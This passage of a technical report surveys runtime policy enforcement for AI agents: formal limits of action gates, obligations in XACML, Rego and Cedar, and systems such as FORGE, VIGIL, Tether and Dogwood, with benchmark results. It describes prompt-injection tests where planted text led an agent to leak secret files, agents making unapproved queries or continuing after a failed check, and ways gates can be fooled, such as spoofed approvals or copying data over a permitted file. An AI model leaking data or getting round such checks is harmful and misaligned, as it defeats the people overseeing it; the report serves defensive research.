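2. It would have the same history, proposal and facts if the agent were following *z*.
3. Because *z* complies, transparency requires the gate to allow the action in that case.
4. The gate is deterministic, so it allows the action in *x* as well.

By induction, the gate allows the whole of *x*, which breaks the constraint. It is therefore not sound, contrary to the assumption.

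It remains to show that the gate can recognise good prefixes. Because the gate is transparent, it allows every good prefix, and because it is sound, it blocks the first bad one. Running it on any finite sequence therefore shows whether that sequence is a good prefix.

This argument needs a small change to Ray's written definition of soundness, which requires only that the actions contain no bad prefix. Constraint 4 has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as enforcing it, and the theorem would be false. The proof works if the definition requires an infinite trace to satisfy the constraint itself.

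Letting a gate decide at random or substitute one action for another does not enlarge the class of constraints it can enforce. Ray acknowledges that much of the theorem follows from the earlier work. The theorem is useful to a company mainly for identifying which assumption fails when a gate cannot enforce a constraint. Transparency is the easiest assumption to give up. Without it, a gate could satisfy constraint 4 by refusing every payment, since there would be no payments to report.

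### What "facts supplied" assumes

The facts in Ray's theorem are a fixed list of yes-or-no answers about the proposed action and what has happened so far. They might include whether a file is confidential or whether a recipient is on the approved list. The theorem assumes that each answer is correct and arrives before the gate decides, but not that anyone knows how to compute it.

This makes it easy to read too much into the theorem. If one of the supplied facts is whether the action would break the constraint, the gate can enforce any safety property by denying the action whenever the answer is yes, as the Cedar policy with `context.breaksLimit` did.

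An attacker may also be able to change the facts a check relies on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates monitors for rules about several actions, such as a rule that an irreversible action on an object needs earlier approval for that same object. Policies that use the timing of actions or the relations between them can distinguish more cases, but they depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write. A gate that treats any message containing the word "approved" as approval has the same weakness as one that lets the model fill in the user's role.

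### The six constraints

Constraints 1 to 3 are safety properties, and a gate can enforce them exactly if it has the following:

| Constraint | Action that completes a violation | State to remember | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment limit | a payment above $500 | none | the amount in dollars |
| 2. Daily total | a payment that takes a recipient's total above $1,000 | today's total for each recipient | which accounts belong to the same recipient, and the date |
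| 3. No outside email after a confidential read | an outside email in an exposed session | one yes-or-no value for each session | which files are confidential and which addresses are outside |

For constraint 2, the trace must include the payments from every session that day. Enforcing any of the three also requires that the action cannot reach its target by another route and that the state is still current when the action takes effect.

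Constraint 4 does not meet the assumption that the constraint is a safety property. Adding a one-hour deadline would make it one, but the gate still could not enforce the constraint, because it cannot stop the hour from passing.

Constraint 5 is a safety property, because the first email with personal data to an unapproved recipient is a violation that nothing can undo. But it breaks the assumption about facts, because whether a text contains personal data often depends on its meaning. The gate then has to rely on a judge, a model that estimates the answer and is sometimes wrong.

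Constraint 6 breaks the assumption that the gate can judge each trace on its own, because it compares the times the assistant offers with those it would have offered for a different calendar entry. This makes it a hyperproperty, a constraint on a set of traces. Schneider observed that ruling out some traces can violate a hyperproperty, but never a safety property. Suppose the assistant chooses at random between offering Wednesday and Thursday, whatever the calendar entry is. If a gate blocks the Thursday offers only when the entry is an interview, every remaining trace was already possible, but a colleague who is offered Thursday now knows that the user does not have an interview.

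## Can a policy require an agent to act?

Constraints 1 to 3 specify what a gate must block, but constraint 4 requires a notice to the finance team after every payment. If the assistant pays Marlow Print and then does nothing, a gate that can only allow or block has no request to act on. Some policy languages handle this with obligations, which are duties attached to a decision or triggered by an action.

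### Obligations in XACML

In XACML, a rule or policy can carry a duty like this one (identifiers shortened):

```xml
<ObligationExpression ObligationId="notify-finance" FulfillOn="Permit">
  <AttributeAssignmentExpression AttributeId="amount">
    <AttributeDesignator AttributeId="amount" MustBePresent="true"/>
  </AttributeAssignmentExpression>
</ObligationExpression>
```

When the decision is "permit", the decision point fills in the amount and returns the duty with the decision. OASIS allows the enforcement point to release the payment only if it understands the duty and "can and will" discharge it. The duty falls on the enforcement point, so it doesn't matter whether the model remembers the notice. (XACML also has "advice", which has the same form but which the enforcement point may ignore.)

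The decision point can omit a duty attached to only one rule, because it returns duties only from rules it has evaluated. Suppose one rule permits payments by the purchasing team and carries the duty, while a second rule permits any payment under $50 and doesn't. Under permit-overrides, the decision point may stop at the second rule, in which case finance is not told about a $40 payment. Attaching the duty to the policy that contains both rules avoids this. A missing amount is less dangerous here than it was for the $500 limit, because an error while filling in the duty makes the whole rule "indeterminate".

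OASIS does not define what `notify-finance` means, so the people who write the policy and those who build the enforcement point have to agree on its meaning. *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a reply on OASIS's mailing list to a question about an email duty, also leaves the meaning to the user. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that generalises XACML beyond XML, renames these duties "obligation notices" but still has no standard definitions for them.

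The timing is also unclear. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022) distinguishes duties due before, during and after access. Constraint 4 is a duty due after the payment, but in XACML's data-flow model the enforcement point fulfils duties before granting access. Finance would therefore be told of a payment that the bank might still reject. The words "can and will" seem to allow a later notice, and Margheri and colleagues suggest that discharging a duty could mean only that the system has taken charge of it. On that reading, the payment can go out while the notice is still queued.

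### When the duty fails

One of OASIS's examples, still in the 2026 draft, lets a physician write to a patient's record provided that an email goes to the patient. *Obligations rear their ugly head* quotes a message in which Polar Humenn objected to this kind of rule. If the email system is down, the enforcement point can't send the email, so it has to refuse access to a record that a surgeon may need.

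When a duty is attached to a refusal, being unable to carry out the duty can let the refused action go ahead. Suppose a refused payment carries a duty to alert the security team by email. A permit-biased enforcement point refuses only if it can carry out the duties that came with the refusal, so under a literal reading of the standard, it must release the payment when the email server is down.

The standard does not specify what happens when a duty fails at the basic type of enforcement point. Andrea Margheri asked about this on the mailing list in 2012. According to a reply in *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, the enforcement point in effect treats the decision as "deny", but the decision itself remains "permit", and there is no way to report the failure to the decision point. In the formal language that Margheri and colleagues later published, a failed duty results in "indeterminate".

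So XACML does not track a duty after the decision is sent. A company that wants to know on Friday which notices are overdue needs a separate record. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), which studies duties in multi-agent systems, suggests what this record must contain: who is responsible, who else may settle the duty, when it begins, when it is due, what counts as fulfilling it and which exceptions apply. The duty's status can be pending, discharged or uncertain, and a later event can revoke a discharge. For example, if the email to finance bounces, the notice is due again.

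### What Rego and Cedar return

Rego has no special construct for duties, but a Rego policy can return any structured data, including a list of them:

```rego
duties contains {"do": "notify_finance", "amount": input.amount} if {
    input.action == "pay"
    allow
}
```

The entry could also include a deadline. Open Policy Agent attaches no meaning to the word `duties`, so the calling program has to read the list and carry out the duties. A program that ignores the list will make the payment and send no notice. XACML at least requires the enforcement point to refuse access if it can't interpret a duty.

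Cedar returns "allow" or "deny" with the identifiers of the policies that determined the decision. A policy can carry a label such as `@duty("notify_finance")`, which has no effect on the decision. The calling program can look up the label and notify finance, but the label is fixed text, so the program has to take details such as an amount from the request.

### AgenticRei

AgenticRei, a prototype presented in June 2026, treats duties as a central part of the policy. It builds on Rei, an older language based on deontic logic, the logic of what someone may, must or must not do. A policy can contain permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which waive obligations. Separate rules, called meta-policies, settle conflicts between these. A logic engine outside the language model evaluates the policy and meta-policies for each tool call and each message between agents.

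One of its examples concerns an agent that makes payments for a financial firm:

- A prohibition stops the agent from making high-value payments on its own.
- A permission allows a payment if the agent presents an approval from the treasury department.
- An obligation attached to that permission requires the agent to file a report with FinCEN, the US agency that collects reports on large transactions, within 15 days.
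- A dispensation waives the report if the other party is legally exempt.
- Two meta-policies give the permission priority over the prohibition, and the dispensation priority over the obligation.

A separate component adds the payment's type to the request before the engine evaluates it. For a high-value payment, the rules give these results:

| Treasury approval | Other party | Payment | Report |
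|---|---|---|---|
| no | any | refused | none |
| yes | not exempt | permitted | due |
| yes | exempt | permitted | waived |

The published policy is less precise than this description. The permission checks for approval but not for the size of the payment, so a small approved payment also triggers a report. The 15 days appear only in a comment, so a program tracking the deadline needs to get it from somewhere else.

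AgenticRei's developers support the design with worked examples and preliminary timings. A decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent on the web request to the engine. That is fast enough to check every tool call, but the timings don't measure whether agents go on to file their reports. The engine always registers the duty before it returns the result of the payment, whatever the model does. The developers acknowledge that fulfilling the duty is up to the agent, and that the system can only track the deadline and audit afterwards. They plan to accept FinCEN's receipt, in the form of a digitally signed credential, as proof of filing.

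### Do the older languages cover only permission and prohibition?

The AgenticRei paper says that XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permission and prohibition, and that existing engines have no construct for a duty that arises from a permitted action. This is wrong about XACML, where `FulfillOn="Permit"` creates such a duty. Elsewhere the paper acknowledges XACML's obligations and correctly describes them as annotations for the enforcement point, with no management of the duty afterwards.

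The older languages also handle the payment example better than claimed. In XACML, one rule can permit approved payments to ordinary parties and impose the reporting duty, while another permits approved payments to exempt parties without it. A Rego policy can omit the report from its list when the other party is exempt. Even Cedar can express the exception to the prohibition by adding `unless { context.treasuryApproved }` to a `forbid`, though the duty would have to go in a label. All three produce the same decisions as the table.

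AgenticRei keeps a duty registered after the decision, so a dispensation can waive it if the other party becomes exempt on day ten. An XACML decision point keeps no record of the duty. AgenticRei also stores each priority between two rules as a named item that an auditor can find, whereas in Cedar the same priority is part of a condition.

The developers make a similar argument about categories. An AgenticRei policy that forbids access to protected health information also covers any record type later declared to be a kind of protected health information. According to the developers, a Cedar or Rego author must list every type or maintain a separate list. But Cedar's `in` operator covers nested groups, so adding the new type to the right group has the same effect. In either system, someone has to classify the new type correctly.

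### Why a gate cannot enforce "eventually"

A richer language can state constraint 4 more clearly, but it cannot enable a gate to enforce it. *Event Systems and Access Control* interprets an obligation, as a first approximation, as a liveness property, meaning that whenever the duty arises, the required event eventually happens. No finite trace can violate this property, because the event could still happen later.

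Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must later be confirmed. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. It must risk either blocking a payment that would have been confirmed or allowing one that never will be, and it cannot reverse a payment it has allowed. Substituting a different action would alter runs in which the agent does confirm, and substituting an equivalent payment would still leave the confirmation uncertain.

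An edit automaton can enforce Ray's rule because it can hold the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, then release both in order. If the agent never proposes the confirmation, the automaton never releases the payment. The gate in the theorem can't do this because it must decide on the payment as soon as the agent proposes it. Ray attributes the gate's weakness to the payment being irreversible, but irreversibility alone doesn't explain it, since a payment still in the company's queue has had no effect yet.

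While a payment is held back, the payment tool cannot return a transaction number and has to report that the payment is queued. The assistant therefore has to write the notice without knowing whether the bank will accept the payment. If the assistant never writes the notice, an invoice due today may become overdue.

Constraint 4 is harder still if each notice must name its own payment. Under Ray's rule, one confirmation covers all earlier payments. With separate notices, at least one could be outstanding at any given time, just as the program never has all its resources closed at once. The automaton would then wait forever. The company can avoid this by releasing each payment with its own notice, if it can accept a different payment order.

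### Four substitutes

A company that cannot enforce "eventually" can usually enforce something close to it. Four arrangements behave differently when something goes wrong:

| Arrangement | Assistant forgets the notice | Email is down | Bank rejects the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour deadline with an alarm | alarm after an hour | alarm after an hour | no notice due |
| No further payment until the notice | next payment blocked | next payment blocked | program must cancel the duty |
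| One tool that pays and then notifies | cannot happen | notice waits in a queue | no notice |
| Enforcement point notifies and then pays | cannot happen | payment blocked | finance has a false notice |

A deadline makes a breach visible. If the assistant pays at two o'clock and finance has no notice by three, the assistant has broken the rule and someone can follow up. Basin and colleagues showed that a gate cannot prevent such a breach, because it cannot stop time from passing.

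A component that can also start actions could prevent it, by sending the notice itself at one minute to three. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt describe enforcement of this kind, in which the mechanism both prevents and causes actions. In related work, *In the Nick of Time*, the mechanism works out the required action from the policy, so nobody has to specify a remedy by hand. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, apply the approach to the EU's data protection law. They classify each event by whether the enforcer can observe it, suppress it or cause it. In their notation, constraint 4 would be:

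```
ALWAYS (FORALL p. paid(p) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY notified(p))
```

Their logic also allows a time limit on `EVENTUALLY`, which helps the enforcer. They call a rule transparently enforceable if the enforcer can guarantee it while intervening only when the rule would otherwise be broken. With a one-hour limit, the enforcer can give the assistant until the last minute to send the notice. Without a limit, there is never a moment when the enforcer has to act, so if it waits for one, the notice may never be sent. It can still guarantee the notice by sending one straight after each payment, but it will sometimes send a notice that the assistant was about to send anyway.

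Besides a policy engine, this requires a payment system that reports every payment and an email system that sends a notice on the enforcer's command. The tools are also less mature than those for access control. Hublet, Lima and colleagues write in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* that earlier enforcers of this type performed poorly and lacked many useful policy features, and they present a faster algorithm.

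**Blocking the next payment** turns constraint 4 into a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce. The program sets an attribute when it releases a payment and clears it when the notice has gone out:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context has noticeDue && !context.noticeDue };
```

This guarantees that at most one payment is unreported at any time, provided that simultaneous requests cannot both read the old value. It does not guarantee a notice for the last payment, because there may be no next payment to block. The attribute also has to persist across sessions. Kaptein and colleagues store values separately for each task, so under their design the user could open a new conversation and pay again. The company could also block the assistant's final message until the notice has gone out, but this does not help if the run crashes before reaching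 that message.

The company can replace the plain payment tool with **a single tool** that pays and then notifies finance, so the assistant no longer has to send the notice. The tool can still crash between the two steps, so it should record the pending notice before it contacts the bank. After a restart, it checks whether the payment went through and sends the notice if it did. Finance may occasionally receive the same notice twice, but it will receive at least one for every payment as long as the record survives and the email system eventually recovers. The drawback is that the rule is now in the tool's code. The policy can only forbid other ways of paying, and an auditor has to read the code to check constraint 4.

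Following XACML's data-flow model, the enforcement point would notify finance before releasing a payment. No payment could then go out unless finance had already been notified, and the duty to notify would be visible in the policy. The drawback is that an email failure would stop all payments. Finance might also be notified of a payment that then fails, but this is easier to deal with, because the first message can say that the payment has been approved and a second can report the result.

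For constraint 4, the single tool is probably the best choice, since a fixed program can write the notice from the recipient and the amount. Other duties need the agent's own work. If the company required the assistant to explain each refused refund to the customer, a program could send a standard message on time but could not write a good explanation. To get one from the assistant, the program could only set a deadline or block the assistant's other actions until it sent an explanation.

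## Do languages built for agents say more, and at what cost?

The three-line Cedar policy for constraint 3 works only if another program records whether the assistant has read a confidential file. Several research groups have designed languages for agents in which the policy itself keeps this record. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues for going beyond existing policy engines.

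### Five missing features

Tallam lists five ways in which engines built for single requests fall short:

- They judge one action at a time, not the agent's whole plan.
- They check one principal, although a person may delegate to an agent that delegates to another agent.
- They have no built-in way to give an agent its delegator's permissions minus some of them.
- They keep no state between requests.
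- They return only "allow" or "deny". Tallam wants six more outcomes: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it, or roll it back.

In the proposed architecture, one component makes each decision using all of this context, and existing controls on the network, identities, devices and data enforce that decision.

The last complaint is too strong. XACML can attach obligations to a decision, and a Rego policy can return any structured data, including `{"decision": "escalate", "to": "manager"}`. The calling program still has to carry out the decision, and no policy language can reverse a payment if the bank won't return the money.

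Delegation is also easier to express than the list suggests. Tallam defines an agent's authority as the permissions that everyone in the chain holds, leaving out any that have expired. Suppose d.ruiz may pay and send email, and passes only email on to a planning agent. If the planning agent calls a second agent that claims it may pay, the second agent's payment fails because the planning agent never had that permission. In Rego:

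```rego
chain_allows if {
    count(input.chain) > 0
    every link in input.chain {
        input.action in link.permissions
        link.expires > input.now
    }
}
```

The `count` line is necessary because `every` is true for an empty list. Cedar cannot loop over the chain, so the calling program would have to work out the shared permissions and pass them in as a set. Either way, the policy depends on the chain being authentic. Tallam secures the chain with cryptography, outside the policy language.

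A gate could likewise receive a plan as a list of intended actions. It could then refuse three $400 payments to Marlow Print before the first one goes out, which would avoid a half-finished job. But the agent may not follow its plan, so the gate still has to check each action.

Tallam calls putting session state into the input of a stateless engine "a correctness and performance pathology, not a solution". Performance suffers if the program calling the engine sends the whole history with each request, but not if it sends one yes-or-no value. Decisions can be wrong if that value is out of date, and a new language does not fix this. Tallam suggests keeping an existing policy language for single requests and wrapping it in a program that handles the rest, which is close to what companies already do with Cedar. In Tallam's tests, the core of such a program narrowed permissions correctly in every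 trial and made decisions in a few microseconds, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a live agent.

### Triggers and changing permissions

Each rule in AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, has a trigger, some predicates and an enforcement action, which specifies the response when the predicates hold. For constraint 3, the trigger would be a call to the email tool, and the predicates would test whether the address is outside the company and whether the session has read a confidential file. The enforcement action could block the email or ask the user about it.

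This is a convenient way to write the rule, but the second predicate needs the same memory as the Cedar version. Ray counts AgentSpec among the gates covered by the theorem on safety properties, so AgentSpec can't guarantee that a notice will eventually follow a payment, even with its separate enforcement actions.

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, can update an agent's privileges as a task proceeds, which is what Tallam calls "narrow". For example, after the assistant opens the invoice, an update could restrict payments to Marlow Print. If a person writes the possible updates in advance, the current privileges are another piece of state, and a Cedar policy could get the same result by comparing the recipient with a stored `context.invoicePayee`.

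An update that a language model writes during the task can fit a job that nobody planned for. But the gate will enforce it exactly, whether or not it matches what the user wanted. A company that allows such updates should probably let them only remove permissions.

### A temporal rule that becomes an attribute

Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that AgentCore supports, shows that a rule about the past may differ little from a stored attribute. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), policy writers can put conditions on earlier events in a `when temporal` clause. The language has operators for checking whether something happened within a period, counting how many times it happened, counting distinct values, and summing values.

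Constraint 3 needs only the `formerly` operator, which checks whether something happened earlier. When the assistant proposes an email, Dogwood's interpreter searches the log of earlier events for a confidential read and puts the result in a field of the Cedar context. Cedar then makes the decision. This is the same mechanism as `context.exposed`, except that the policy now contains the instruction for filling in the field, so an auditor no longer has to find it in a separate program.

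The language leaves it to the policy writer to account for simultaneous requests. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent proposes three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 cap. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word so that the policy adds up requested transfers makes it refuse the third. Counting requests works like the reservations described for constraint 2, though a transfer that later fails would presumably still count unless the policy corrects for it.

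Dogwood's first release also can't express constraint 2 exactly, because periods tied to the clock, such as a calendar day, were still only planned in August 2026. A limit of $1,000 in any 24 hours would keep the assistant within the daily limit, but it would also refuse some payments that the daily limit allows. If the assistant paid Marlow Print $1,000 at four in the afternoon, it couldn't pay Marlow Print anything at nine the next morning.

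### Following influence between agents

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a gate called FORGE that records which earlier events could have influenced an email. A log shows only which events came earlier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes the gate, which an earlier version of the paper called PCAS.

FORGE keeps a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. It links each new node to the earlier nodes it depends on. A tool result depends on the call that produced it. A model's message is treated as depending on every message in its prompt, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. The graph may therefore include influences that never occurred, which can make the gate block actions it should allow.

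Policies are written in Datalog, the logic language behind Rego. With predicate names adapted to the office assistant, constraint 3 looks like this, where `:-` means "if":

```
Exposed(e) :- ConfidentialRead(e).
Exposed(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Exposed(d).
Deny(a)    :- OutsideEmail(a), Exposed(a).
```

The second line refers to itself, so exposure spreads along a chain of any length. With a single agent that keeps its whole history in the prompt, every message after the confidential file has entered the prompt is exposed, and the rule usually gives the same answers as a stored flag. The answers differ when two agents share a session. The table shows what happens when the assistant tries to email the café:

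| Who has read the merger plan | One flag for the session | One flag for each agent | FORGE rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | deny | deny | deny |
| A second agent, which sent the assistant a summary | deny | permit | deny |
| A second agent, which sent the assistant nothing | deny | permit | permit |

A flag for the session blocks the café order in the last row, although the assistant knows nothing about the plan. A flag for each agent misses the summary. FORGE gets both right if the company's real concern is information leaving the building. (Constraint 3 as written refers to the session, so a strict reading would forbid the email in the last row too.)

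A program could produce the FORGE column with Cedar by attaching a flag to every message. It would mark each new message "exposed" if anything the message depends on is exposed, then pass Cedar the flag of the message that proposes the email. Rego could also search the graph itself with `graph.reachable`. Given the same graph, the older languages could therefore make the same decisions as the Datalog rule. The Datalog rule states in the policy how exposure spreads, and the company can use the graph for other rules without designing a new flag for each. All of these approaches need a program that records the links. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if that record is faithful and every relevant action passes through the gate.

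A rule that follows influence links doesn't work for constraint 2, because a daily total has to include every payment, related or not. If two agents each pay Marlow Print $600 at the same time, neither payment influences the other, so the rule would not add them together.

### What FORGE's tests measure

The test closest to constraint 3 used an agent that had to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained planted instructions to send top-secret files to an outside address. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent leaked them in all five trials. FORGE was tested with two policies, one of them at two clearance levels. In all three set-ups, the agent leaked nothing and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Runs took 7.6 to 11.1 seconds with FORGE, compared with 5.3 without it. These results show that FORGE can block this attack, but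 five trials are too few to measure how reliably it does so.

In another test, several agents looked up US drug labels to assess whether a medicine causes a side effect. The rule required a supervisor to approve each new session of the agent making the query. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. Blocked agents asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average time from 59 to 67 seconds.

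Palumbo and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the airline and retail sections of τ²-bench. The agents had the written rulebook both with and without FORGE. FORGE raised the average share of successful attempts from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks, though Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. The first version of the paper reported a rise from 48 to 93 percent in policy compliance, not task completion.

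These tasks provide little evidence about the value of recursion. GPT-5.2's score on the airline tasks rose from 63.0 to 77.5 percent with FORGE, and Reddy and colleagues raised it from 61.2 to 71.6 percent with four short Python functions. The experiments differ in other ways, but it seems that any gate that checks a cancellation against the booking could produce much of the improvement.

The clearest price appears in AgentDojo, a test suite in which text planted in tool outputs tries to redirect an agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and the program repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Palumbo and colleagues compared that precaution alone with three additions to it:

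| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| a model picks which tools the task needs | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, checks on where each action and its arguments came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Much like constraint 3, the policy in the third row lets one event change what the agent may do from then on. It also restricts where confidential data may go, and the agent completes fewer than half as many tasks. The policy in the last row checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It allows nearly twice as many completed tasks as the third row's policy and stops almost as many attacks. Those checks need the dependency graph, so this result is the best evidence that the graph is worth keeping. A company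 might still prefer the simple choice of tools, which let the agent complete more tasks and let through about three attacks in a hundred.

### Order and shared values

Some rules apply to a particular object, such as a requirement that someone approve an invoice before the assistant pays that same invoice. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed a language around such rules. It has ready-made forms for an action that must never happen, one that needs an earlier action, and one that needs a later action. A variable can tie the two actions to the same value. With its patterns abbreviated, the invoice rule is:

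prec(pay with invoice = *x*, approve with invoice = *x*)

For rules that fit none of the forms, the language has the symbols of temporal logic. Constraint 3 becomes

□ ¬(outside_email ∧ ◇⁻ confidential_read),

where □ means "at every step" and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier step". In words, the assistant never sends an outside email that has a confidential read somewhere before it. The Cedar policy with `exposed` enforces the same condition.

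The invoice rule needs more memory than one flag, but Cedar can still express the decision. The program keeps a set of approved invoices, and the policy tests `context.approvedInvoices.contains(context.invoice)`. VIGIL's version is better for an auditor because one line shows which earlier action counts and which values must match.

VIGIL can also express the rule that a notice must follow every payment. It checks such a rule only when the run ends, so for constraint 4 it would report a missing notice but not prevent it.

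VIGIL turns each rule and the recorded events into a formula for an SMT solver, which also identifies the call that broke the rule. Li and colleagues tested it on 152 recorded runs of agents using skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. They had labelled 72 runs as breaking a rule in the skill's documentation and 80 as harmless:

| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
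|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |

The test favours rules about order and shared values, which VIGIL was built to handle. On 629 runs from AgentDojo, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL found 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and AgentSpec found 290 with 41. Li and colleagues used Progent as a list of permitted calls, so its many false alarms may be due more to the lists they supplied than to the language. They also group PCAS with systems that cannot keep track of earlier events, which is hard to reconcile with FORGE's graph.

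Some of VIGIL's errors came from translating a skill's documentation into a formal policy. A language model drafts the policy, using only actions and values that appear in the run. In one case, the documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged moving a single meeting. Drafting took 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds VIGIL needed for an average run. A company can store and reuse the policy, which could otherwise change from one run to the next, and should probably have a person read it first.

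The researchers also ran published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alerts in 216 runs, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. One Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a command-line program was out of date, but after the version check failed, the agent went on to run commands that were each acceptable on their own.

### Labels that travel with files

An agent with a shell can move confidential data without reading it into its prompt. In an example from *Tether*, the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. A gate that uses a session flag to track confidential reads must either count the copy as a read and block every later upload, or ignore the copy and let the inventory out.

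Tether, a gate for agents that use a shell, gives each file a label such as "Public" or "Sensitive". It also keeps a separate label for the agent, which covers everything the agent has read. A file's label stays with its data through any number of copies, so copying the inventory makes the report sensitive. The copying doesn't change the agent's own label, so the gate blocks the second upload but would allow the agent to upload something else.

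Tether is another way to handle a shell call that has many effects. It runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It keeps the changes only if the policy permits all of them. The record of requests doesn't show which bytes went where, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first.

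A Cedar policy could test the same labels if a program stored them as file attributes. The program would have to contain all of Tether's rules for updating labels after a copy, a download or a deletion, and most of the difficulty is in those rules.

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two collections of programming and system administration tasks. Within the runs whose actions Tether can model, it blocked all 344 that contained an attack and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 percent. They compared it with Auto Mode, the check in Claude Code that asks a model to approve commands:

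| Gate | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The researchers refined Tether's policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so a company is likely to get worse results on new tasks. They also excluded runs that use databases or background processes. By their count, 20% to 30% of the runs need something that can judge content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious.

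### What Tether's proofs establish

Tether's language is embedded in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved seven statements about the policy in their experiments. One is that data labelled "Secret" never enters the agent's context if none is there when the run starts. Another is that such data never reaches a host outside the local network.

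The proofs cover sequences of permitted actions of any length. They work by induction, showing that if the condition holds before a permitted action, it also holds afterwards. Cedar's solver checks only the decision and takes the value of `exposed` as given. In Tether, Lean also checks the rules for updating labels, so one proof covers both the memory and the decision. For a company that wants a guarantee about whole runs, this is a larger advance than any new way of writing the rule.

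A language model drafts the proofs. This is safe because Lean rejects faulty ones, but the model may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, which leaves the question open.

The proofs describe abstract actions such as "copy this file to that one", but don't show that Tether recognises every real copy. The researchers tested this by generating sequences of file operations and by asking another agent to break in. Early versions missed some routes, including hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the attacking agent's success rate on ten tasks fell from 40 percent to zero, which is encouraging but not proof that Tether catches every copy.

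The guarantee also depends on the initial labels. If someone labels the merger plan "Public", the plan can leave the company even though every theorem remains true. The guarantee also requires the operating system, the network proxy and the software that runs the Lean program to work correctly.

### Whether a rule can ever block anything

AWS argues that controlling agents through policies works at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agents. Languages with memory make policies harder to reason about. Dogwood's temporal conditions do not work with Cedar's automated analysis, and InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Palumbo and colleagues note that checks on recursive FORGE policies are not always complete.

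Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Before installing a policy, a company might want to check whether it can ever block anything, since a policy that never blocks is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can always answer this question for policies with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero.

The proof uses a Minsky machine, a very simple kind of computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. One kind of instruction adds one to a counter and goes to another line. A second kind tests a counter. If the counter is zero, the machine goes to one line, and otherwise it subtracts one and goes to a different line. A third kind stops the machine. These machines can still carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies to them too.

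Ray turns each machine into a policy:

1. The policy remembers the machine's current line and its two counters.
2. Whenever the agent takes an action called `tick`, the policy carries out one instruction.
3. The line that stops the machine is the policy's bad state.

The gate blocks a `tick` only if that `tick` would take the machine to its stopping line, so the policy can block something exactly when the machine eventually stops. An algorithm that answered Ray's question for every policy would also determine which machines stop, and no algorithm can do that for every machine.

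Such a policy is easy to enforce because the gate does only one addition, subtraction or test at each `tick`. The theorem limits only what a company can learn about a policy in advance, since no general method can answer the question about all possible futures.

Ray then describes a restricted class of policies for which an algorithm can always answer. The class covers spending caps, quotas, a rule that an agent must log in before access, and a rule against sending anything after the user revokes permission. Its main restrictions are that counters never go down, the policy compares each counter only with fixed numbers, and a rule for each recipient uses only that recipient's counters. Separate parts of the policy may not depend on each other's memory.

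The daily limit shows why these restrictions help. Any total for Marlow Print above $1,000 exceeds the limit, whether it is $1,001 or $5 million, so the algorithm can treat all such totals as one value. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because payments to others do not affect that total. This reduces an infinite number of possible histories to a finite number of cases. Each day also gets a new counter, so the algorithm does not have to handle the old one being reset to zero at midnight.

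The algorithm's memory use grows at most polynomially with the policy's length, so the problem is in PSPACE. The search may still take exponential time in the worst case. Ray judges that the common least-privilege rules in Progent fit the restricted class.

Some ordinary business rules break the restriction. "Never make more payments than managers have approved" compares two counters that both grow. The difference between them can rise and fall, and it is zero when they are equal, so comparisons of this kind can simulate the counters of a Minsky machine. A refund that lowers a supplier's daily total also breaks the restriction. Some policies that break it can still be analysed. If refunds cannot take the total below zero and the gate never lets it exceed $1,000, each supplier has only 1,001 possible totals in whole dollars, and a program can search them all.

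## What happens when a rule depends on what an action means?

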